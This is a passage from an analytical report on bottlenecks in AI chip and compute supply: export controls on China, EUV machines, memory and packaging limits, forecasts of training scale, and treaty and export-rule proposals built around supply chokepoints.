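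China is trying to build its own EUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had a prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype is still far from a machine that a factory can run day and night, but it is evidence that the controls may not work forever.

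### Did the controls slow China or speed up its own supply?

The argument that the supply cuts slowed China rests on how much computing power it can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, and Chinese factories still don't use EUV machines in production. The computing power that the world's chip designers sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. To keep up, China would have to expand production at that rate on an older, less efficient process.

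The opposite argument is that each restriction helps China's young chip industry by removing the foreign competitor it most needs protection from. When Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips freely, few had reason to accept a slower domestic chip with less mature software. The controls gave Huawei and SMIC customers who had few alternatives, and gave the government a stronger reason to pay for new factories.

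The controls did not keep China out of frontier AI, but its progress in AI models is only weak support for this second view. Akimitsu reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in one 2025 sample, and American organisations 68. On OpenRouter, a platform that directs users' requests to many models, Chinese models handled about two-thirds of the activity in July 2026. But a count of models gives a small one the same weight as a huge one, and use on one platform doesn't measure training. Chinese developers could also have trained these models on imported chips or found ways to need less computing power, so the figures are very limited evidence about China's chip factories.

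A hypothetical example shows how both arguments can rest on correct figures. Suppose that without controls China would get 100 units of computing power a year from imports and 10 from its own factories, and that with controls it gets 10 from imports and 20 from its own factories. The controls would then double its own supply but cut its total by almost three-quarters, from 110 units to 30. If the total then grew 3.5-fold a year with controls and 2.5-fold without them, China would need almost four years to catch up with the total it would have had without controls.

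Timing makes the second argument harder to prove. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, years before the controls on advanced AI chips, so some of the later progress would have happened anyway. China's total supply is also uncertain because, as Ansari notes, export controls don't include a way to check where chips go after they are sold.

The controls have probably reduced China's supply of accelerators so far. China had to replace better imported chips with a limited number of domestic ones, and no evidence suggests that domestic output has grown enough to fill the gap. The controls have probably also increased investment in Chinese memory and lithography. Whether that investment eventually outweighs the loss depends mainly on how soon China can make HBM and EUV machines in quantity, which was still unclear in 2026. The experience with gallium gives some reason to doubt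 that replacement will be rapid, although the United States and its allies put much less money and effort into gallium than China has put into chips.

### What each case can show

| Case | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters at US suppliers, 1978–2013 | Losing a small, hard-to-replace supplier does disproportionate damage | The effect of losing a supplier as dominant as TSMC |
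| Japanese earthquake, 2011 | Losses spread to customers, suppliers and their partners | How much of the national loss came from supply links and how much from lost electricity |
| Amazon cloud outage, 2025 | A shared service can disrupt a whole region while its existing machines keep running | How much AI training stopped |
| Helium shortage, 2026 | Leading chipmakers kept growing for eight months with about 30% of world supply missing | Whether they could survive a larger loss, or the same loss in a market without slack |
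| Chinese limits on gallium and germanium, since 2023 | Higher prices did not quickly create new gallium producers | The effect of a complete stop on chip output |
| US limits on HBM for China, since December 2024 | Buyers stock up before a control takes effect, and a seller with other customers loses little | The effect on Chinese accelerators once stocks run out |
| No EUV machines for China | A factory can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV | What Chinese factories would have achieved with EUV, or when China will have its own machines |

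## Projections of how the bottleneck moves

An AND/OR diagram leaves out time, so it can't show how long a stock of parts delays a loss of output, or which input will limit output once some suppliers have expanded faster than others.

### Adding time to the network

Mathematicians add time to a flow network by copying every point once for each period, which produces a time-expanded network, as defined in *A special case of maximum flow over time with network changes* (Chawla and Sheridan, 2026). A delivery that takes one quarter becomes a link from the sender in one quarter to the receiver in the next. A storage link from each point to its copy in the next period represents goods in stock. Capacities can differ between periods, so a factory that opens in the third quarter has no capacity in the first two. The max-flow min-cut theorem applies because the result is an ordinary flow network,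 and a cut in it is a list of suppliers with dates.

In the first year of the invented supply chain, memory limited output to 90 thousand accelerators a quarter, and the sites had room for 110 thousand a quarter. This example ignores delivery times and assumes that accelerators without a site can wait in a warehouse. In a normal year, the sites install 360 thousand accelerators.

If both sites close for the first quarter, 90 accelerators pile up. The sites can then install 110 a quarter, 20 more than arrive, so they install 330 by the end of the year. If they close for the fourth quarter instead, they have no time to catch up and install only 270. For the early closure, the minimum cut consists of the sites in quarters two to four (3 × 110 = 330). For the late closure, it consists of memory in the first three quarters (3 × 90 = 270) and the closed sites, which add nothing.

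A quarter without memory is worse, because memory has no spare capacity to make up the loss later. The 90 accelerators stay missing until somebody expands memory production. Delivery times also matter, because if memory takes a quarter to reach the packager, a fourth-quarter stoppage at the memory makers reduces next year's installations rather than this year's.

These cuts are easier to find than the number of copies suggests. Chawla and Sheridan note that with unlimited storage, a point that has joined the source's side of a cut stays there in every later period. In the example, each cut therefore includes memory capacity up to some date and site capacity from then on, which leaves only five cuts to compare. Like any flow network, the copies still treat memory and logic as interchangeable, so an analyst of accelerator supply would copy the AND/OR diagram instead.

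The method also needs to know the delays in advance. Gottschalk, Koster and colleagues (2016) point out in *Robust Flows over Time* that when deliveries may be late, each combination of delays produces a different time-expanded network. Solving them all is manageable for a small supply chain. If up to two of ten deliveries could be late, there would be 56 networks to solve, rising to 1,024 if any number of the ten could be late.

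### The invented supply in its second year

Suppose that every layer except the sites expands in the second year. Capacities are again in thousands of accelerators per quarter.

| Input | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 120 | 150 |
| Memory (H1, H2, H3) | 50 + 30 + 10 = 90 | 100 + 60 + 30 = 190 |
| Packaging | 100 | 170 |
| Sites (S1, S2) | 60 + 50 = 110 | 60 + 50 = 110 |
| Output | 90 | 110 |

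The sites are now the bottleneck, and output is halved when it falls to 55 or less. Losing S1 would halve output because it leaves room for only 50, but losing S2 would not, because it leaves room for 60. Losing H1 leaves memory for 90, so halving output through memory requires losing both H1 and H2. The minimal halving sets have changed from {logic}, {packager}, {H1} and {S1, S2} to {logic}, {packager}, {S1} and {H1, H2}.

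Two sets persist because each has only one supplier. The other two changed because of growth elsewhere. S1 has become a single point of failure without growing, because the site layer no longer has slack. H1 is no longer a single point of failure, although it has doubled its output.

Widening one bottleneck can create a new critical set in another layer. A third site with room for 20 would raise output to 130 and take S1 off the list, since losing S1 would still leave 70. But the higher output would add {H1, H3} to the list, since losing both would leave enough memory for only 60.

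Stocks of uninstalled accelerators can also delay the effect of a packaging stoppage. The factories can now make 150 accelerators a quarter, while the sites can install 110. If customers keep buying all 150, warehouses will hold 160 by the end of the year, and the packager could then stop for more than four months before installations fell. In practice, many customers would cut their orders long before then, removing the surplus and the protection it provides.

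### Lost production and lost power

The second-year projection covers new accelerators, but training throughput depends on the installed stock. Suppose 1 million accelerators are installed and 90,000 more are due next quarter. If the whole quarter's production is lost, the stock stays at 1 million instead of reaching 1.09 million, about 8% below plan. If 30% of the stock loses power, 300,000 accelerators stop at once.

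The smaller loss can reduce total computation more. If nobody makes up the missing production, developers lack 90,000 accelerators for the whole following year. A 30% power failure would have to last about three and a half months to cause as large a reduction, and most power failures are much shorter.

Fast growth also increases the shortfall from losing a quarter's additions. If the real stock grows at the same rate as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 26% a quarter. Losing one quarter's additions would then leave it about 20% below plan, not 8%.

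### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, compared with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. It used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the largest run each of four limits would allow. Some inputs were linked, so simulated futures with fast growth in chip production also tended to have fast growth in power.

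| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts. An on-trend run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long:

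27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW.

The supply estimate starts with about 40 GW of American data centre capacity in 2024. Growth of 15% a year would bring that to 90 GW by 2030, of which ordinary computing would need about 60 GW. The estimate assumes that the best-supplied company would have a third of the remaining 30 GW and would use 80% of its share for one training run. That gives about 8 GW, slightly more than the run needs.

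"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" (Epoch AI, 2024) concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would become the tightest limit, followed by chips. It projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

### The forecast after two years

Packaging has grown as projected, by about 70% in 2025 and perhaps 60% in 2026. The total number of chips is also on course. The study's central estimate for the largest run is 100 million H100-equivalents, which it assumes would be 26% of the world's chips, so the total stock would have to be about 385 million. Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. The stock would have to grow 1.8-fold a year to reach 385 million by the end of 2030, which is slower than sales have grown recently.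 This comparison is rough because the two counts compare chips at different levels of arithmetic precision.

The study was less accurate about logic. It considered it plausible that AI chips would take over TSMC's newest production lines but left this out of its main projection, and in its model the supply of wafers had no significant effect by 2030. The study missed the 2026 shortage of 3-nanometre logic partly because it pooled 3- and 5-nanometre production, which can hide a shortage in one of them.

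The evidence on power is mixed. The study gave delivery times of up to two years for transformers, and some now exceed three. But in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expected the United States to add roughly 20 GW of capacity that year, compared with the study's central projection of about 8 GW a year on average. Given the construction delays described earlier, actual growth could be above or below that pace.

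Rising rents for old chips suggest that new chips are scarcer than powered buildings. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the price of renting an H100, a chip launched in 2022, had risen by around 30% since November because customers could not get newer models. If only powered buildings were scarce, their owners would replace H100s with newer chips that do more work per watt, and demand for H100s would weaken.

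The 2024 ranking was a forecast for 2030, so it could still prove right. But chips appear to be the tighter limit in 2026, and the study itself described power as more adaptable than chips, because the energy industry is less concentrated and has expanded quickly before.

### From packaging to lithography machines

Patel describes the bottleneck moving from packaging to power and data centres, and then to the chips themselves, with memory and logic both in short supply. He expects that by 2028 or 2029 the limit will be the number of EUV machines that ASML can build.

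The order follows from how long each layer takes to expand. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. Patel also thinks that little of the capacity used for phone and PC chips is left to move to AI chips. TSMC is expanding and plans to invest up to $56 billion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* But its new factories will need EUV machines too.

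His estimate of the EUV limit begins with one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which need about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic. Each wafer passes through an EUV machine 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Older logic and memory bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes about 590,000 passes a year. Making one gigawatt of these chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

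Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML can make about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, and Patel expects little more than 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the total to about 700 in 2030, enough for 200 GW of chips a year if every machine were used only for AI chips.

The table tests his date. It starts with 275 machines, assumes deliveries of 90, 95 and 100 in the last three years, and allocates half of the machines' time to AI. The two demand columns start from the 20 GW that Patel expected in the United States.

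| Year | Chips that EUV allows (GW a year) | Demand doubling each year | Demand growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| 2027 | 61 | 40 | 30 |
| 2028 | 74 | 80 | 45 |
| 2029 | 87 | 160 | 68 |
| 2030 | 101 | 320 | 101 |

EUV machines become the limit in 2028 if demand doubles every year, but only around 2030 if it grows by half each year. Patel leaves out improvements in the machines' speed. If each gigawatt required two and a half machines instead of three and a half, the 2028 date would move to 2029. His date is plausible, but it depends on demand continuing to grow very fast.

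Money alone would not remove this limit quickly. Three and a half machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for a gigawatt data centre. But ASML depends on suppliers such as Zeiss, where a few specialists make the mirrors, and training more takes a long time. Patel also says these suppliers do not believe the AI companies' demand forecasts and expand less than their customers want. The suppliers could change their minds about demand sooner than they could train more specialists.

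Chipmakers could fall back on older 7-nanometre factories, which can work without EUV. Patel thinks this is possible but unattractive, because each chip made there would have less computing power and would lose time exchanging data. He argues that the difference is larger than raw speed suggests, citing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which he says can serve some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation. But both generations use the same manufacturing process, so the gain came from design. Patel accepts that designers could achieve some of the same gain in chips made at older factories.

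### Capacity that serves users

Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that developers would use 80% of their chips for training in 2030. The argument was that a developer uses about as much computing power to serve a model as to train it. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, serving last year's model takes one unit for every four used to train the new one.

So far serving has taken a much larger share, about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power that year, about the share that the study assigned to a single training run.

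Demand from users may be growing faster than the capacity to serve them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025, depending on the length of users' requests. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Serving capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while token use is growing about tenfold.

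These ranges are too wide to predict when a shortage would begin. With long requests and high demand, it has already begun. With short requests and low demand, capacity starts 100 times larger than demand, and the gap would take a little over four years to close. The estimate covers only about 40% of the world's AI computing power, but including the rest at similar efficiency would delay the shortage by less than a year. The larger uncertainty is whether tenfold growth can continue, since higher prices would discourage some use.

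Patel's figures for Anthropic show how serving customers can crowd out training. If the company added $60 billion of revenue in ten months, it would need about $40 billion of computing power to serve the new customers. At $10 billion a gigawatt, that is 4 GW, which is more than the company's total use in March 2026 and includes nothing extra for research.

The hypothetical developer has 500,000 accelerators, of which 250,000 serve users. Suppose its total grows 2.5-fold to 1.25 million, while serving users comes to require four times as many accelerators, or 1 million. The developer then has 250,000 left for experiments and training, the same number it started with. More efficient serving would free some of the 1 million. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity to serve AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power.

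Serving also depends more on memory. A chip can read all the tokens of a prompt together, which takes mostly calculation. But it writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each step, so memory speed usually limits how fast it can write.

### If money becomes the limit

All these forecasts assume that somebody keeps paying for expansion. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay about the cost of training systems, argues that this will become impossible unless AI is a transformative commercial success. The largest system cost $4–5 billion in 2024 and about $22–28 billion in 2026. On that trend, it would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

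The essay attributes growth in computing power to larger budgets and to more computing power per dollar. The largest system's computing power has risen about 3.55-fold a year, but the amount a dollar buys rises only 1.4-fold a year. If budgets stop growing, growth will come only from what a dollar buys. Another 2,000-fold increase, like the one the essay expects between 2022 and 2028, would then take 22 years.

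A commenter on the essay objects that chip designers would cut their large profit margins if budgets stopped growing. The author replies that this could happen only once and would save at most 2.8 years. The commenter also expects chip production to keep growing by about 30% a year and chips to improve by 20% a year, which together would increase computing power 1.56-fold annually. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Both therefore expect a severe slowdown if budgets level off.

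It is less clear whether budgets will level off by 2028. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, also projects that the largest systems will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. But it argues that AI companies' revenue, which had been tripling every year, would exceed that amount before 2030 if the trend continued. It lists a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons growth could stop, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

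Investment has kept pace so far. The largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is about 54% a year. SemiAnalysis put the combined 2026 spending of Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft at $600 billion. If that total kept growing at 54% a year, it would reach about $3.4 trillion in 2030. A $770 billion system would then take almost a quarter of it, up from around 4% in 2026. Funding is unlikely to be the first limit in 2027, but it could easily be by 2030.

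A funding stop would reduce new orders in every layer at once, while the installed accelerators kept working.

### Assumptions that change the order

Epoch AI's projection that power will limit AI training before chips do depends heavily on how fast American data centres grow. The study treats AI's power supply as what is left after other uses, so a small change in total growth has a large effect. AI would get 11 GW in 2030 if growth were 10% a year and 59 GW if it were 20%, compared with the study's estimate of 30 GW. At about 26% growth, the largest training run could draw some 26 GW, and power would allow roughly as large a run as the central estimate for chips. Companies' plans for 2024 and 2025 implied 32% growth if completed on time.

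The study deliberately used only the growth in power supply that utilities and analysts forecast. Developers who build their own power plants could exceed that forecast, and the researchers estimated that power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. Patel's interview has a section titled "Scaling power in the US will not be a problem". The disagreement is largely about how much the equipment and permit delays described earlier will matter.

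Data could also become the tightest limit. The study assumes 20 tokens of training data per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests 240 for very sparse models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. With a fixed amount of data, using twelve times as many tokens per parameter would cut both the model's size and the operations in the training run to one-twelfth. The bottom of the data range would fall from 6 × 10²⁸ to 5 × 10²⁷ operations, below every other limit. The figure of 240 is an extrapolation from much smaller experiments, and the study left out synthetic data, which could raise the limit again.

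*AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed computing capacity, not 26%. Using the lower figure reduces the power and chip limits about tenfold. Their order stays the same, but both fall below the on-trend run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. *AI in 2030* also projects that installed capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year and training runs 4- to 5-fold. If runs grew 4.5-fold a year without becoming longer or more efficient, the largest would need about 70% of the world's capacity after five years. One of the two trends would probably have to change before then.

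Growth rates can also mislead when an analyst compares them without capacities. A calculator from a Stanford course sets the growth of computing supply equal to the slowest of its inputs. Its default rates are 45% a year for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy, so energy always comes out as the limit. But a slowly growing input limits nothing while it has slack:

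years until an input becomes the limit = ln(capacity ÷ present need) ÷ ln(growth factor of need ÷ growth factor of capacity).

If the need for an input grows by 45% a year and its supply by 15%, the input becomes the limit immediately if it has no slack. If its capacity is three times the present need, it becomes the limit after 4.7 years. A forecaster who knows both growth rates exactly but is unsure whether capacity is two or four times the present need can only place the date between three and six years away.

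## How governance proposals use chokepoints

A treaty can take longer to negotiate than a bottleneck lasts, so anyone drafting rules around a chokepoint has to consider whether it will still matter when the rules take effect. They also have to decide whether to use it for monitoring, restriction or resilience. Monitoring means counting what passes through the chokepoint. Restriction means refusing supply to some buyers or capping total supply. Resilience means adding alternatives so that losing the chokepoint does less damage.

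### One finding, three policies

In the invented supply chain, one firm makes all the logic, so inspectors could count the logic for every accelerator in one place. A government that wanted to keep accelerators from a rival would try to control the firm's exports and discourage competitors. A government whose own industry relied on the firm would instead pay someone to compete with it. The finding that {logic} is a minimal cut set supports all of these policies, although they can't all succeed at once.

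Monitoring needs a set of suppliers that no accelerator can bypass, which is a minimal cut set for a complete stop. Inspectors who counted memory only at H1 would miss every accelerator with memory from H2 or H3, so they would have to cover all three makers. A government that only wants to halve the supply could do so through H1 alone. For resilience, the likelihood of failure also matters, so the two unreliable sites may deserve funding before the logic maker. These differences follow from the AND/OR diagram, but the published proposals don't rank their targets this way.

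Accelerators are easier to count at a stage of production that handles few other products. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) production meet this condition, but an inspector at a leading-edge logic factory would have to separate accelerator wafers from a much larger number of wafers for phones and PCs. Accelerators make up an even smaller share of chips than of wafers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

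### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to threaten human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement, each with a veto. The researchers accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

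The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The hypothetical developer's run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations is 90 times the 10²⁴ limit, which its cluster would pass after about three hours.

To enforce these limits, the draft requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or memory to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, but one of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks is well over the limit. The number 16 comes from a calculation of how long a prohibited run would take on unmonitored chips:

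time = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation).

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

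Monitoring of new chips begins at the few factories that make the logic and the HBM, and continues through testing, packaging and assembly until the chips are in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's council could also cap annual production at these factories, so that no country could build up a large stock, leave the agreement and train a dangerous model before others could react.

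Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of every council member, initially the United States and China. Equipment is treated more strictly because a chip lasts a few years, while a factory can produce chips for much longer. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor equipment.

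Most of the factories are in Taiwan, whose status the two leading members dispute. To address this, the draft cites a precedent from nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover chip factories, though China would have to accept it.

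### Which part of a treaty would fail first

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it. Four would ban training runs above a certain size, with thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. All four would prohibit the invented developer's run. Two would do so because of the run's size, and the other two because the developer's cluster has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which exceeds their limits of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰.

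Any such treaty has to stop misuse of monitored chips, bring new chips under monitoring, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how each task becomes harder as the computing power needed for a violation falls.

Production monitoring works fairly well whether a violation needs a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, because it tracks every chip from the factory. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the handful of plants that make the chips.

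Controls on chip factories would weaken if a dangerous model needed much less computing power. Plants that make frontier AI chips are currently too large and complicated to build in secret, but fewer or simpler chips might be enough for such a model, and a smaller, less advanced factory could make them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect this in the next few years. They also argue that a hidden factory would still be easier to find than a hidden cluster, so the search for undeclared clusters would fail first.

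Enforcing the 16-chip limit would be a serious problem because the outside detection methods examined are already unreliable for clusters hundreds of times larger than 16 H100-equivalents. For smaller clusters, enforcement would depend on honest declarations, sales records and informants.

Tracking new chips does not solve this. At recent growth rates, monitoring all chip production for two years would cover about 84% of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't shrink as the total grows. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted to the companies that owned them. They think governments could trace most of the rest, and estimate that around a million are unexplained.

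They conclude that production monitoring would work partly by assuming that the monitoring system in the draft treaty is technically sufficient. They leave out legal and commercial obstacles. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is probably the hardest part.

### Cloud companies as reporting points

Many developers rent their accelerators from cloud companies, so a government can also count computing power there. These companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network. Ansari rates the use of these records as ready today, unlike most mechanisms a treaty would need.

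The United States had rules of this kind under an executive order of October 2023. The order required companies to report large training runs and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with fast internal links, which would have included the invented developer's cluster. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers who rented enough computing power for a very large run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

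The order set its threshold for customer checks at 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues calculated in early 2024 that renting enough computing power for that many operations would cost at least $100 million, so these checks would not affect ordinary customers. They also argue that governments should decide who gets access and cloud companies should only carry out those decisions, because a company earns more by approving doubtful customers.

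Cloud reporting misses developers that own their data centres, and each provider sees only its own customers. Cloud computing also has more firms to deal with than packaging or lithography. Automatic classification can help with the volume, and Ansari cites a system that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. But suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the system is wrong 5% of the time for both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 training runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alerts would be false. No one has systematically tested such classifiers on customers who try to disguise their jobs.

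### Rules in force in late 2026

Governments mostly restrict hardware at present and do little monitoring of it.

| Rule | Main use | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips, memory and chipmaking equipment | Restriction | Sales to China and some other countries |
| US licence condition for Nvidia's H200 | Restriction of one market, to protect supply to another | Sales of H200s to China |
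| Chinese export licences for gallium and germanium | Restriction | Sales of raw materials |
| EU AI Act | Monitoring | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
| US Executive Order 14421 | Security and resilience | Purchases of foreign grid equipment |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The rule relies on the developer's own figure for the computing power used, rather than on a chokepoint in the hardware supply. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but developers take part voluntarily.

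Export controls have a similar gap once a chip has been sold.

### Testing the H200 condition

Nvidia may sell its H200 accelerator to China only if the sales don't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI suggests that its component accounts could be used to check whether this condition is met. It doesn't publish such a check itself, so the one below is only an illustration.

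Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 500,000 H200s, each with one logic die and 141 gigabytes of memory. Suppose also that yields and the memory price are the same as in the earlier B300 example, and that 60 dies fit on a logic wafer and 30 packages on a packaging wafer.

| Component | Needed for 500,000 H200s | Share of 2025 world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 12,500 wafers | 0.3% |
| Packaging | 17,500 wafers | 2.7% |
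| Memory | $0.9 billion | 2.5% |

The condition concerns what American customers would lose, which depends on which inputs have spare capacity as well as on these seemingly small shares. If packaging plants have spare lines, packaging 500,000 more chips would not reduce other customers' supply. But if memory makers have already sold everything they can produce, the memory for those chips could otherwise have gone into about 245,000 B300s. The order would then reduce supply to other customers unless it used memory that newer chips can't use or led the memory maker to add capacity.

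Whether exporting H200s takes up manufacturing capacity also depends on when the chips are made. Exporting those already in Nvidia's warehouse would take no further capacity because their memory and packaging have already been used, though American customers might still have wanted those chips. For new chips, an official would need to look at capacity in the quarter when the factories would make the components.

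The accounts are too imprecise to prove that the effect is zero, because the gap between the low and high estimates of packaging capacity in 2025 is about five times what the H200s need. The accounts also show which designer used the components, but not which country's customers received the chips. An official could use the accounts to put a rough upper limit on the loss and identify the scarce input, then ask the exporter for contracts showing that its supplier had spare capacity.

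Given the memory shortage in late 2026, a strict reading of the condition would block almost any sale of newly made H200s. A looser reading might allow sales as long as Nvidia still delivered every existing American order on time. The two readings could lead to opposite decisions on the same application, so the choice of baseline matters more than the precision of the accounts.

### Concentration as leverage and as risk

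In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep the chip supply chain concentrated, because they may one day want to slow AI development and could do so more easily if a few factories made all the chips. He recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, or at least allowing exports only to countries likely to accept future inspections. He also wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to use cloud services instead, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres.

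Barnett advises governments to act early because some changes are hard to undo and nobody can say in advance how much spread would be too much. He classes a loss of control over chip production as difficult to reverse, and progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. He also co-wrote the draft treaty, so the two documents should not count as independent support for each other.

The argument for reducing concentration is that an earthquake, a war or a blockade could cut off supply from the same factories. The studies of disasters in the United States and Japan found that losing a hard-to-replace supplier can do far more damage than its share of costs suggests. Governments have invested heavily in domestic chip production, partly for this reason.

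A change to the invented supply chain shows how directly these aims conflict. Losing the only logic maker cuts output from 90 to zero. If a second maker with a capacity of 60 opened in another country, losing the first would cut output only to 60.

| | One logic maker | Two logic makers |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost if the first maker has an accident | 90 | 30 |
| Output a government can withhold by controlling the first maker | 90 | 30 |
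| Firms that inspectors have to cover | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows are the same because the diagram doesn't distinguish between an accident and a government order. Any new supplier that reduces the risk from accidents also reduces the leverage of whoever controls the old one, unless the same government controls both.

Adding suppliers weakens monitoring much less than it weakens restriction, because inspectors could cover two firms, or even five, as long as every firm admitted them. This suggests that supply resilience conflicts mainly with restriction. A treaty that relied on counting could allow new factories in countries that had agreed to inspections, which is close to Barnett's minimum condition.

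The type of diversification matters as well. When TSMC opens a plant in Arizona, an earthquake in Taiwan threatens a smaller part of the supply, and inspectors still deal with only one company. However, the new plant does not protect against a failure of TSMC itself, or of ASML, whose machines TSMC needs in both places. Stockpiling parts also helps factories through a short interruption without adding suppliers, but a country that stockpiles finished accelerators can hold out longer against a restriction.

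Governments can't fully control how concentrated supply is. China is building its own supply chain, and TSMC is adding packaging partners because it can't expand fast enough alone. Ansari warns that a system designed around concentrated manufacturing depends on a condition its designers do not control. The safer choice is probably to design monitoring that still works with several suppliers.

### Objections and replies

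Denying chips to a country gives it a reason to make its own. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could eventually create a separate supply chain, which would reduce the influence of the countries imposing the controls. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose ones fail to stop evasion. The usual reply is that building a complete supply chain takes years, if not decades, and the evidence so far suggests that the controls have reduced China's supply. This reply supports temporary restrictions better than permanent ones. The draft treaty would instead let members keep buying chips as long as they accept monitoring. A country that can buy chips has less reason to build its own expensive supply chain, although it may still want one in case the agreement collapses.

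A target can also retaliate, as China did with its gallium ban. Retaliation may even take effect sooner than the original control. A country that can't buy new accelerators can keep using its installed ones for years, while a factory that loses an essential material has only weeks or months of supply in stock. Before restricting exports, a government should therefore identify which of its own minimal cut sets the target controls. Stockpiles, second suppliers and jointly agreed controls reduce this danger. None of the proposals described here measures the potential losses from retaliation.

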